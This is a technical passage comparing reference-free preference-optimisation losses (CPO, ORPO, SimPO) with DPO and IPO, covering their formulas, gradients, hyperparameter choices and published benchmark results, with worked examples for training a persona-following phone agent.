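CPO with a weight of 1 can be close to plain SFT or to a plain preference loss, depending on whether the software sums or averages the likelihood term over tokens. For the example pair, the preference loss pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with equal strength, β σ(1.5) = 0.082. Summing over tokens, as in the formula, adds 1 to the upward push, which makes it about 13 times as strong as the downward push. Averaging over the 60 tokens adds only 0.017, so the two pushes stay nearly equal.

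### CPO in translation

Xu and colleagues began with a problem in the training data. For 73% of sentences translated into English, the output of their starting model, ALMA-13B, scored higher than the human translation on KIWI-XXL, an automatic quality metric. SFT on the human translations would therefore often teach the model to produce worse translations than it already could.

For each source sentence, they took the human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA. They marked the translation with the best automatic score as chosen and the worst as rejected. They then trained a 12-million-parameter adapter on about 22,000 pairs, with β = 0.1. The table shows the average KIWI-XXL scores.

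| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

In the fourth row, adding the likelihood term to DPO closed almost three quarters of the gap to CPO when translating from English, and nearly all of it when translating into English. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO therefore came from the likelihood term, not from dropping the reference model. Dropping the reference model did no harm and saved the memory and compute needed to run it. The preference loss also mattered, since SFT on the same chosen translations helped much less.

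KIWI-XXL was also one of the two models used to select the chosen translations, so its scores could partly reflect training on its own selections. Xu and colleagues had four bilingual speakers rate 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had written which. The average rating improved modestly, from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. The raters preferred the CPO model's translation in 37.5% of cases and the original model's in 22.2%, and the rest were ties.

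Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones in which words were randomly deleted or swapped. The score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, so the model learned more from good rejected translations than from obviously broken ones. This is encouraging for persona pairs, where the rejected trajectory is also competent. The analogy is imperfect, because persona trajectories differ only in whom they suit and not in quality, as the translations do.

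### What SFT does to the rejected output

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen replies in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the chosen ones and sometimes exceeded it.

The SFT loss has no term for the rejected reply. Two replies to the same message tend to share a topic, a tone and much of their vocabulary, so training on the chosen reply also makes the rejected one more likely. The effect is probably at least as strong for two trajectories that use the same action format and share most of their steps.

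Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT needs a mild penalty on the rejected output. ORPO adds one:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ L_OR.

L_SFT is the likelihood term, here averaged over tokens, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Odds and the odds ratio

ORPO first computes the average log-probability per token and converts it back to a number between 0 and 1:

P(y | x) = exp(log π(y | x) / |y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens. P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds of an output are P / (1 − P), so a P of 0.5 has odds of 1 and a P of 0.8 has odds of 4. The odds ratio divides the chosen output's odds by the rejected output's, and the penalty is

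L_OR = −log σ(log(odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻))).

The margin is the difference between the two log-odds. In the example, both trajectories now have an average log-probability of −0.75. For each, P is 0.47 and the odds are 0.90, so the odds ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.693. At the start of training, the averages were −0.8 for the chosen trajectory and −0.7 for the rejected one, so the chosen trajectory had slightly lower odds and the loss was 0.793.

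Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to produce the output as not to produce it. That would be true if ORPO computed the odds from the output's actual probability, but it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The actual probability of the chosen trajectory is e⁻⁴⁵, so 1 − π is practically 1 and the odds practically equal the probability. Without the averaging, ORPO's odds ratio would therefore be practically the same as the probability ratio that CPO uses.

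Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain ratio of the two P values because odds require less suppression of the rejected output. Suppose the chosen trajectory's log-probability stays at −0.75 per token and the margin has to reach 2. The rejected trajectory must then fall to −2.75 per token with a ratio of P values, but only to −2.23 with odds. When they trained the same model both ways, the plain ratio quickly pushed the rejected outputs below −4 per token, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had started to overfit. They consider the milder penalty important because ORPO starts from a model that has not yet learned the task, and harsh penalties at that stage could damage its general writing ability.

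### ORPO's gradient

With the minus sign that the paper's main formula omits, the gradient of the penalty is

−δ [∇ log P(y⁺ | x) / (1 − P(y⁺ | x)) − ∇ log P(y⁻ | x) / (1 − P(y⁻ | x))],

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)). The factor δ works like DPO's weighting factor and is 0.5 when the odds are equal.

Only ORPO has the 1 − P denominators. They amplify the gradient when an output's likelihood P is high: 1 / (1 − P) is 1.1 when P is 0.1 and 10 when P is 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that the amplification happens when the likelihood is low, which is the reverse. In the example, the factor is 1.9. The penalty is mild, as they intended, because with λ = 0.1 it pushes on each average log-probability with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.095, while L_SFT pushes the chosen one up with a strength of 1.

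The penalty doesn't necessarily stay mild. Phone actions follow a fixed format, so a trained agent may assign high probability to most of their tokens. If both trajectories had an average log-probability of −0.05, P would be 0.95 and the factor would be about 20. The penalty would then be about as strong as L_SFT, with a strength of about 1, even though λ is still 0.1.

### Choosing λ

Hong and colleagues compared three values of λ with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

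| λ | Chosen outputs | Rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more probable | no decrease, stay close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | more probable | less probable |
| 1.0 | less probable | less probable, with a wider margin |

The last row shows likelihood displacement: the chosen output's probability falls despite the likelihood term. Neither part of the loss directly lowers that probability, so the fall must come through the parameters that both outputs share. With OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, λ = 1.0 lowered the probability of the rejected outputs, while that of the chosen outputs rose about as much as under SFT. A value of λ that is safe for one model and dataset may therefore be too high for another.

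On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability in several subjects, λ = 1.0 scored lower than λ = 0.1 in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but higher in the humanities, science subjects and roleplay. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high λ adapts the model too closely to the chosen responses, which helps with open-ended answers and hurts where only one answer is right. A phone agent faces both kinds of decision, since the choice between an incognito and a normal window depends on the user's preference, while tapping the wrong button is an error.

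Some codebases call ORPO's λ "beta", which complicates comparisons between methods. In ORPO, λ weights the whole preference loss, while β in DPO and CPO scales the margin inside the sigmoid.

### The original ORPO results

Hong and colleagues mainly tested whether one training stage could replace two. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers against GPT-4's, Mistral-7B trained with ORPO won 11.3% of comparisons. Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same model with SFT and then DPO, won 11.0%. The uncertainty is about one point for each, so the two tied, which is a good result for ORPO because it uses one stage fewer.

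The larger advantages are harder to trust. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 6.4% of comparisons with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT and DPO. But all the DPO runs used β = 0.1, and in the same setup Llama-2 trained with SFT and DPO produced outputs that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, which suggests the baseline was badly tuned. They also used a reward model to compare outputs from smaller OPT models. On HH-RLHF, ORPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, its win rate ranged only from 49% to 58%.

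Compared with DPO, ORPO made answers to the same instruction more similar to each other and answers to different instructions less similar. An agent that follows personas should likewise behave consistently for one persona and differently for another. However, this result may not carry over to personas, because the test used instructions about entirely different things, while two persona inputs can share the same task and screen.

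### ORPO after a separate SFT stage

Projects that compare several methods often start all of them from the same SFT model. This is fair in one sense, but ORPO was not designed to start from an SFT model.

If the SFT stage used the same chosen outputs, L_SFT repeats that training and the model may start to memorise them, especially if they come from a small set of hand-made trajectories. If the SFT stage used other data, the model still learns something new from L_SFT. The SFT stage also makes tokens more predictable, which increases 1 / (1 − P) and strengthens the penalty from the first update. A λ that suits the model before SFT may therefore be too high afterwards.

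ORPO uses the SFT model only as a starting point. Its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from that model, so λ, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit the drift.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, suggest dropping L_SFT in this situation, because L_OR already contains a likelihood term. They rewrite it as

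L_OR = −log P⁺ − log(1 − P⁻) + log[P⁺(1 − P⁻) + P⁻(1 − P⁺)],

with P⁺ and P⁻ for the two values of P. The first term is indeed the SFT loss per token. But the last term can cancel it. If P⁺ and P⁻ are both 0.47, L_OR is 0.693, and if both fall to 0.01, it is still 0.693. L_OR alone therefore doesn't keep the chosen output probable.

Dropping L_SFT worked well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO scored 14.8% without a separate SFT stage and 13.4% after one, but it scored 24.1% when L_SFT was removed and the SFT stage was kept. A good starting point and a low learning rate can apparently provide much of the effect of an anchor.

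### Two kinds of anchor

CPO and ORPO replace the reference model, which ties the policy to its starting point, with a likelihood term that ties it to the chosen data. DPO's loss need not rise when the chosen and rejected trajectories both lose probability, but the likelihood term does. If the chosen trajectory's log-probability falls by 5 from its reference value instead of rising by 3, the likelihood term is 8 higher, or 0.13 per token, and minimizing it pushes the log-probability back up.

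Alfano and colleagues say ORPO's advantage is that its SFT term keeps the policy near the data and stops probability from moving to outputs outside it. Hong and colleagues' run with λ = 1.0 suggests that the term does not always stop this shift, and that it has to be large enough compared with the preference loss. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, in which adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the loss of refusals, support the general idea and show that the term can be combined with a reference model.

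The likelihood term trains the agent to copy everything in the chosen output, including things that nobody meant as a preference. If an annotator scrolled too far and had to scroll back, CPO and ORPO train the agent to do the same. DPO compares the chosen trajectory with the rejected one, so a detour that appears in both mostly cancels. The likelihood term also keeps raising the probability of the chosen output until it reaches 1, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Copying helps when the chosen outputs are better than what the model would produce itself, as in Xu and colleagues' translation data, and harms the model when they are worse.

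Neither anchor directly protects behaviour outside the dataset, because DPO's loss also uses the reference model only on the outputs in the pairs.

The choice of anchor also affects which starting models are suitable. A reference model is a poor anchor if it can't do the task yet. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on preference pairs without SFT. On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO did poorly, while CPO did about as well as it did after SFT. This fits the idea that CPO's likelihood term substituted for SFT. But KTO, which learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, also held up without SFT, and it has a reference model and no likelihood term. The likelihood term may explain CPO's result, but it isn't the only way to do well without SFT.

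### When every trajectory is both chosen and rejected

Suppose the browser pair appears under both personas, with the labels swapped, and the model ignores the persona at the start of training, so that the log-probabilities are −48 and −28 in both cases. The preference losses and the weighting factors (σ of the negative scaled margin, which is δ in ORPO) are then:

| Objective | Privacy-first: loss | Privacy-first: weight | Utility-first: loss | Utility-first: weight |
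|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| ORPO | 0.793 | 0.55 | 0.603 | 0.45 |

Making the incognito trajectory more likely under both personas lowers the loss on the privacy-first example and raises it on the utility-first one. Under DPO these effects cancel at the start of training, so only changes that depend on the persona lower the total loss. CPO's preference loss gives the privacy-first example more than seven times the weight of the other, so it first makes the longer, incognito trajectory more likely for utility-first users too. If the model kept ignoring the persona, this would stop only when both trajectories had the same total log-probability. Under ORPO it would stop when they had the same average log-probability per token, which is much closer to where they started.

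For a well-trained agent, CPO's imbalance may be small. At a log-probability of −0.05 per token, the totals are −3 and −2, and the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The imbalance grows as the difference in length increases and as the text becomes less predictable, so it should be worse for agents that write out their reasoning before each action.

The likelihood term treats the personas more evenly. It trains the model on each trajectory once, with the matching persona in the input, so each trajectory remains probable for its own persona. This should counteract the extra displacement that Razin and colleagues predict for outputs that are chosen for one input and rejected for another.

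The likelihood term provides only a weak training signal about the difference between the personas, though. Where the routes diverge, a model that ignores the persona can at best give each route a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per example. Using the persona can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.69, out of a total likelihood loss of 45 for the incognito trajectory. The rest of the loss comes from format, wording and steps unrelated to the choice.

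The likelihood term can even weaken the distinction between personas. Training on the incognito trajectory for privacy-first users may also raise its probability for utility-first users, much as SFT raised the probability of rejected replies in Hong and colleagues' experiment. The preference loss has to undo this. If λ is too low, the agent may learn to carry out both routes well but largely ignore the persona when choosing between them.

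## SimPO: length-averaged likelihood and a target margin

SimPO drops the reference model, as CPO and ORPO do, but doesn't replace it with a likelihood term. Its loss compares only the average log-probabilities of the two outputs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed it to remove a mismatch in DPO between the score used in training and the likelihood of the text the model generates.

### Where DPO's score and the likelihood disagree

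DPO scores an output by how much its log-probability has changed from the reference model, but the trained model generates text without a reference model. The chosen output can therefore have the better DPO score and still be less likely than the rejected one. Suppose training on the browser pair were only half as far along, with log-probability changes of +1.5 for the chosen trajectory and −1 for the rejected one. The DPO margin would be +2.5, so DPO would count the pair as correctly ordered. But the chosen trajectory's log-probability would average −0.775 per token, lower than the rejected one's −0.725.

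Meng and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback with DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. They suspected that this mismatch makes the model's answers worse, so they used the average log-probability as the score in SimPO.

Length-averaged likelihood only roughly predicts what a model writes. Beam search, which builds several candidate texts in parallel, often uses it to rank them, but ordinary sampling doesn't use it. The browser agent's behaviour also depends mainly on the one action where the routes diverge. The mismatch is real, but how much it matters for an agent is less clear.

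### The loss on the example pair

The SimPO loss for one pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|] − γ),

where |y| is again the number of tokens and γ is a positive number, the target margin. Both trajectories in the example average −0.75, so the bracket is 0. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is −log σ(−1) = 1.313 and the weighting factor is σ(1) = 0.73. Without γ they would be 0.693 and 0.5.

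CPO gives the same pair a similar weight, 0.82, but only because the chosen trajectory is longer. In SimPO, the extra tokens don't affect the margin, and the pair gets a strong gradient because its margin is zero, which is below the target.

This matters when the same pair appears under both personas. At the start of training, SimPO weights the privacy-first example at 0.77 and the utility-first one at 0.69, whereas CPO weights them at 0.88 and 0.12. SimPO is therefore much less likely to raise the probability of the longer trajectory under both personas.

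A β of 2 looks enormous next to DPO's 0.1, but SimPO divides it by the output's length. The gradient is

−β s [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|],

where s is the weighting factor. Before this factor, the coefficients on the total log-probabilities are 2/60 = 0.033 for the chosen trajectory and 2/40 = 0.05 for the rejected one, somewhat below DPO's 0.1. Meng and colleagues see the division as an advantage, because long outputs otherwise dominate the updates. It also means that a shared opening no longer cancels exactly, which matters more for trajectories than for chat replies.

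### What length normalisation contributes

Meng and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn. Their Mistral-Base model went through SFT on public data before preference training on UltraFeedback. Mistral-Instruct was an existing chat model that generated the responses in its own preference pairs. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and uncorrected win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

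| Loss | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| With γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, the models produced long and repetitive text, and their answers grew by 22% to 26% in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, the win rate fell by 13 points even though the answers were 6% shorter, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

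The version without length normalisation also failed to learn from pairs whose chosen response was shorter than the rejected one. In these pairs, the average log-probability of the chosen response stayed below that of the rejected response. A loss computed on total log-probabilities gives such pairs little weight, as CPO's preference loss does with the utility-first example. CPO's likelihood term still trains the model on the shorter trajectory, but SimPO has no such term.

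Meng and colleagues also added length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Mistral-Base's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO, but lowered Mistral-Instruct's from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to the data, since chosen and rejected responses differed strongly in length only in the Mistral-Base set. Averaging over tokens therefore accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO for Mistral-Base on this benchmark. Persona pairs that differ systematically in length are closer to the Mistral-Base data.

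### What the target margin does

In sports versions of the Bradley-Terry model, a term like γ represents home advantage. SimPO gives this advantage to the rejected output, so the chosen output's score must be higher by γ for an even chance of winning. Training continues to increase the scaled margin after it reaches γ, whereas IPO stops at its target. The gradient weight is still 0.5 when the scaled margin equals γ, and with γ = 1 it falls to 0.27 at twice γ.

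The target corresponds to a gap of γ/β in average log-probability per token, so neither β nor γ is very informative alone. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gap is 0.5, which makes the chosen output's tokens about 1.65 times as probable, on average, as the rejected output's. Doubling both β and γ leaves this gap unchanged but makes the weight fall more steeply around it.

A gap of 0.5 is large for an agent whose actions are predictable. If both trajectories have an average log-probability of −0.05 per token, the chosen one can rise by at most 0.05. Nearly all of the gap must come from the rejected trajectory, whose total log-probability would have to fall from −2 to about −20.

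The gap can also be far below the target when the agent already behaves as the user wants. Suppose training starts from the reference model and changes only the action where the routes diverge, raising the probability of the incognito window from 20% to 97%. The averages become −0.774 and −0.785, a gap of about 0.01, and the pair's weight is still 0.73. Training would keep changing the wording of other steps to widen the gap, even though this no longer affects the user.

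Meng and colleagues varied the target margin γ and found that models trained with a higher γ ranked more held-out pairs correctly. As γ increased, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A higher γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and too high a value could cause the model to degenerate. The drop in log-probability resembles likelihood displacement, which SimPO's loss permits, as DPO's does.

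DPO also has a margin, but it depends on the reference model and varies by pair. In the example it is −20 before scaling. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes length-normalised DPO as SimPO with a margin that varies by pair. The paper argues that length-normalised DPO puts more emphasis on pairs that the reference model already separates, and may therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels. This advantage is probably small for rule-based persona labels, which contain few errors.

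### Recommended settings

Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. They searched learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Two of their best settings use a γ outside the recommended range, and a later one uses a β far outside it.

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
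| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better-labelled pairs | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 10⁻⁶ |

The ratio varies almost sevenfold, so a value tuned on one model and dataset is only a starting point for another. Ahrabian and colleagues ran a wide search with Phi-3 Medium and recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 with γ near 1.2, a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2. They suspect that lower values of β worked better because their training responses had a different average length. They also found SimPO less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which is useful when a project can do only a few training runs.

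The learning rate matters more than either number. At 10⁻⁵, ten times the highest rate in the table, SimPO can produce a model that writes incoherent or endlessly repeated text.

### What limits drift

Meng and colleagues found that leaving out the reference model cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. But without a reference model, SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. They name three things that limit drift in practice: a small learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects and tasks, and large models' general tendency to learn new data without forgetting the old. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the SFT model on held-out chosen responses, and a higher β reduced it further. They also concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model.

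Their later experiments show how much the learning rate matters. After users reported that the released Llama 3 model had become worse at other tasks, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (general knowledge). Scores are in percent.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
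| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. Gemma-2-9B lost nothing in mathematics at rates up to 10⁻⁶, so the safe range depends on the model. A persona dataset for phone agents is small and narrow, which removes the second of the three safeguards and makes the choice of learning rate more important.

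Ahrabian and colleagues measured drift from the SFT model on the trained models' own responses. At each method's best settings, the divergence was 55 for DPO, about 44 for SimPO and about 41 for length-normalised DPO. These figures are sums over tokens, and SimPO's responses were 23% shorter than DPO's. Dividing by average length gives about 0.46, 0.47 and 0.40, so SimPO drifted about as far per token as DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues still warn that SimPO can diverge drastically without a reference model, and they prefer length-normalised DPO where such divergence would be harmful.

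*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh outputs caused little forgetting. SimPO, which also learns from bad outputs but takes them from a fixed dataset, behaved more like SFT and drifted further from the original model for the same performance on the new task. This suggests that using a fixed dataset is a cause of drift. The comparison did not include DPO, so it can't show whether a reference model would have reduced the drift.

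*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO's basic form from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, much as Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a KL penalty. The derivation yields CPO's score, and length normalisation and γ are practical additions. When Çağatan and Akgün used the entropy bonus in online training on a summarisation task, it did not reliably prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every such run ended no better than SFT, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin stabilise SimPO, which would mean that its entropy-based derivation explains little of its success. They ran each configuration only once, so the evidence is limited.

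*SPO* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) reports that SimPO and CPO train efficiently but tend to over-optimise, which makes the model worse. To prevent this, it replaces −log σ with a function that has its minimum at a finite margin, an idea close to IPO's.

### Adding a likelihood term: CPO-SimPO

CPO-SimPO adds CPO's likelihood term to the SimPO loss:

L_CPO-SimPO = L_SimPO − λ log π(y⁺ | x).

Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, the TRL library's guide to CPO, says that combining CPO with SimPO makes training more stable and improves performance, but gives no figures. The model card for *Llama 3 Instruct 8B CPO SimPO*, a model trained this way, has no scores either.

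Meng and colleagues tested the same combination on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with mixed results. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% with SimPO alone to 41.4%. On GSM8K, in a different test format from the one above, the original model scored 68.7%, SimPO 55.7% and the combination 64.1%, so the likelihood term recovered about two thirds of the loss. DPO scored 54.5% on the same data, so using a reference model did not prevent the loss.

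Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation, because it does more harm in mathematics, where a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. In a phone agent, the likelihood term may likewise preserve the agent's ability to complete tasks but make it follow the persona somewhat less closely.

As in CPO, the effect of λ depends on whether the software averages or sums the likelihood term over tokens. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient of the SimPO loss with respect to each average log-probability in the example has size 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. A likelihood term with λ = 1 adds 1 to this size for the chosen trajectory if the software averages, or 60 if it sums.

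In the December 2024 edition of TRL, selecting the SimPO loss leaves the likelihood term on with a weight of 1, so users have to set that weight to 0 to get SimPO. The other defaults are β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which give a target gap of 5 per token. This is ten times the target in ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, which uses β = 2 and γ = 1. At TRL's values the example pair has a weight of 0.62, and widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 per token only lowers it to 0.61, so training gives well-ordered and badly ordered pairs nearly the same weight. If the likelihood term is an average over tokens, the upward push on the chosen trajectory is also about 17 times the downward push on the rejected one, so a run labelled "SimPO" with these defaults would be mostly SFT.

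## How the five objectives compare on text tasks

The table sets the five losses side by side. All of them also need a learning rate.

| Objective | Score of an output | Loss | Reference model | Likelihood term | Length normalisation | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | change in log-probability from the reference model | −log σ of the scaled margin | yes | no | no | β |
| IPO | change in log-probability from the reference model | squared distance from a target margin | yes | no | not in the original formula | τ |
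| CPO | log-probability | −log σ of the scaled margin | no | yes | no | β, weight of the likelihood term |
| ORPO | log-odds of the geometric mean of the token probabilities | −log σ of the margin | no | yes | yes | λ |
| SimPO | average log-probability per token | −log σ of the scaled margin minus γ | no | no | yes | β, γ |

The controlled comparisons use chat, summarisation and mathematics tasks, where one answer is assumed to be better for every user. They show how well a model learns from preference pairs with each loss and how much that depends on tuning, but they don't test whether the model follows a persona.

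### One procedure for every objective

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight objectives, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO but not CPO. They used the same two stages for each, SFT and then training on a fixed set of preference pairs, and tuned each objective separately. To isolate the effect of the loss, they excluded trajectory supervision and methods that generate new outputs during training, so their results don't directly cover agents.

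To fit ORPO into this procedure, the researchers ran it after SFT and removed its likelihood term. Besides the gain on AlpacaEval 2, this raised the Arena-Hard score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.4% with one-stage ORPO to 15.3%. DPO reached 17.5% from the same SFT model. The comparison was fair to one-stage ORPO, which the researchers trained for up to two passes through the data, with its own search over λ. It did best at λ = 1.0, the value at which Hong and colleagues had seen the probability of the chosen outputs fall.

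They also gave ORPO a β, which scales the difference between the two log-odds:

L = −log σ(β [log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻)]).

With β = 1, this is the original penalty. A smaller β makes a pair's weight fall more slowly as its log-odds difference grows. At a difference of 2, the weight is 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.27 with β = 0.5, so training continues to learn from pairs that would have had little effect under the original penalty.

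For each objective, the researchers usually tried at least six values of β (τ for IPO) and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. For chat, they trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraChat conversations and then on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the 3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with those in a validation set. For mathematics, they used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, which needs no judge. All scores are in percent.

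| Training | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO, two-stage with β | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
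| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |

All four objectives improved greatly on SFT and scored close to one another. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, their scores are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.8, so ORPO's lead over DPO could easily be chance. SimPO's deficit in mathematics is more likely to be real. It trails DPO by about 1.3 points at both model sizes, while scores varied by at most 0.4 points across random seeds. However, about 70% of the gap at 14 billion parameters comes from one of the six benchmarks.

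With the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning the added β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points. Without that gain, ORPO would have scored about 24.8% and come last of the four instead of narrowly first.

Every objective scored higher when it started from an SFT model than from the raw model, but the SFT stage didn't need much data. With 5% to 10% of UltraChat (roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations), most methods reached at least 95% of their full-dataset score. This is useful for a project with little preference data, although a general chat dataset can't teach an agent the format of phone actions.

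### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The larger gap in the study is between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO are pairwise, so their loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected outputs' scores. The other four methods are pointwise. They raise the chosen output's score and lower the rejected output's score separately, each against a fixed standard. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods scored 26.8% to 28.3% and the pointwise methods 20.8% to 23.2%. The two groups were about level in the 3-billion-parameter chat tests and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics tests.

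Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters more than which score it uses. They attribute this to differences between prompts. Suppose the two answers to an easy request deserve scores of 5 and 4, and the two answers to a hard request deserve 1 and 0. A pairwise loss uses only the difference within each pair, which is 1 in both cases. A pointwise loss pushes the 4 down and the 1 up, although the answer with the 4 is better, so the model uses some of its capacity to represent how good the answers to each request are in general. In experiments with small networks on artificial data, networks trained with pairwise losses ranked answers more accurately once they were large enough.

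This finding doesn't help much in choosing among the five objectives, because all five use pairwise preference losses. CPO and the original ORPO also include a likelihood term that depends only on the chosen output. That term was removed from ORPO before the main comparison, so the experiments can't show whether it brings back some of the weakness of pointwise methods.

The conclusion is also a little too general. On mathematics at 14 billion parameters, SimPO was 0.5 points ahead of the best pointwise method but 1.3 points behind DPO, so it was closer to the methods it is supposed to beat. A score based on the ratio π_ref / π itself, instead of a logarithm, reached 28.4% with a pairwise loss and 27.5% with a pointwise loss. Changing the score therefore lowered the result by 4.4 points from DPO's 32.8%, while changing the ranking type lowered it by only another 0.9. Ranking type seems to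 matter most only among scores that already work well.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Results from 2024 were quite different. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods, and it scored higher than all of them on AlpacaEval 2 in each of four set-ups. One set-up used Llama 3 8B, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. The later study by Gorbatovski and colleagues used almost the same set-up, but with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores from both studies.

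| Objective | Llama 3 8B, 2024 comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| CPO | 10.8 | not tested |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 27.7 |

The models and some training details differ, so the overall rise from the left column to the right one is weak evidence about the methods. The order of the methods is more informative. SimPO led ORPO by almost 10 points and IPO by almost 8 in the left column, but both leads disappeared in the right one.

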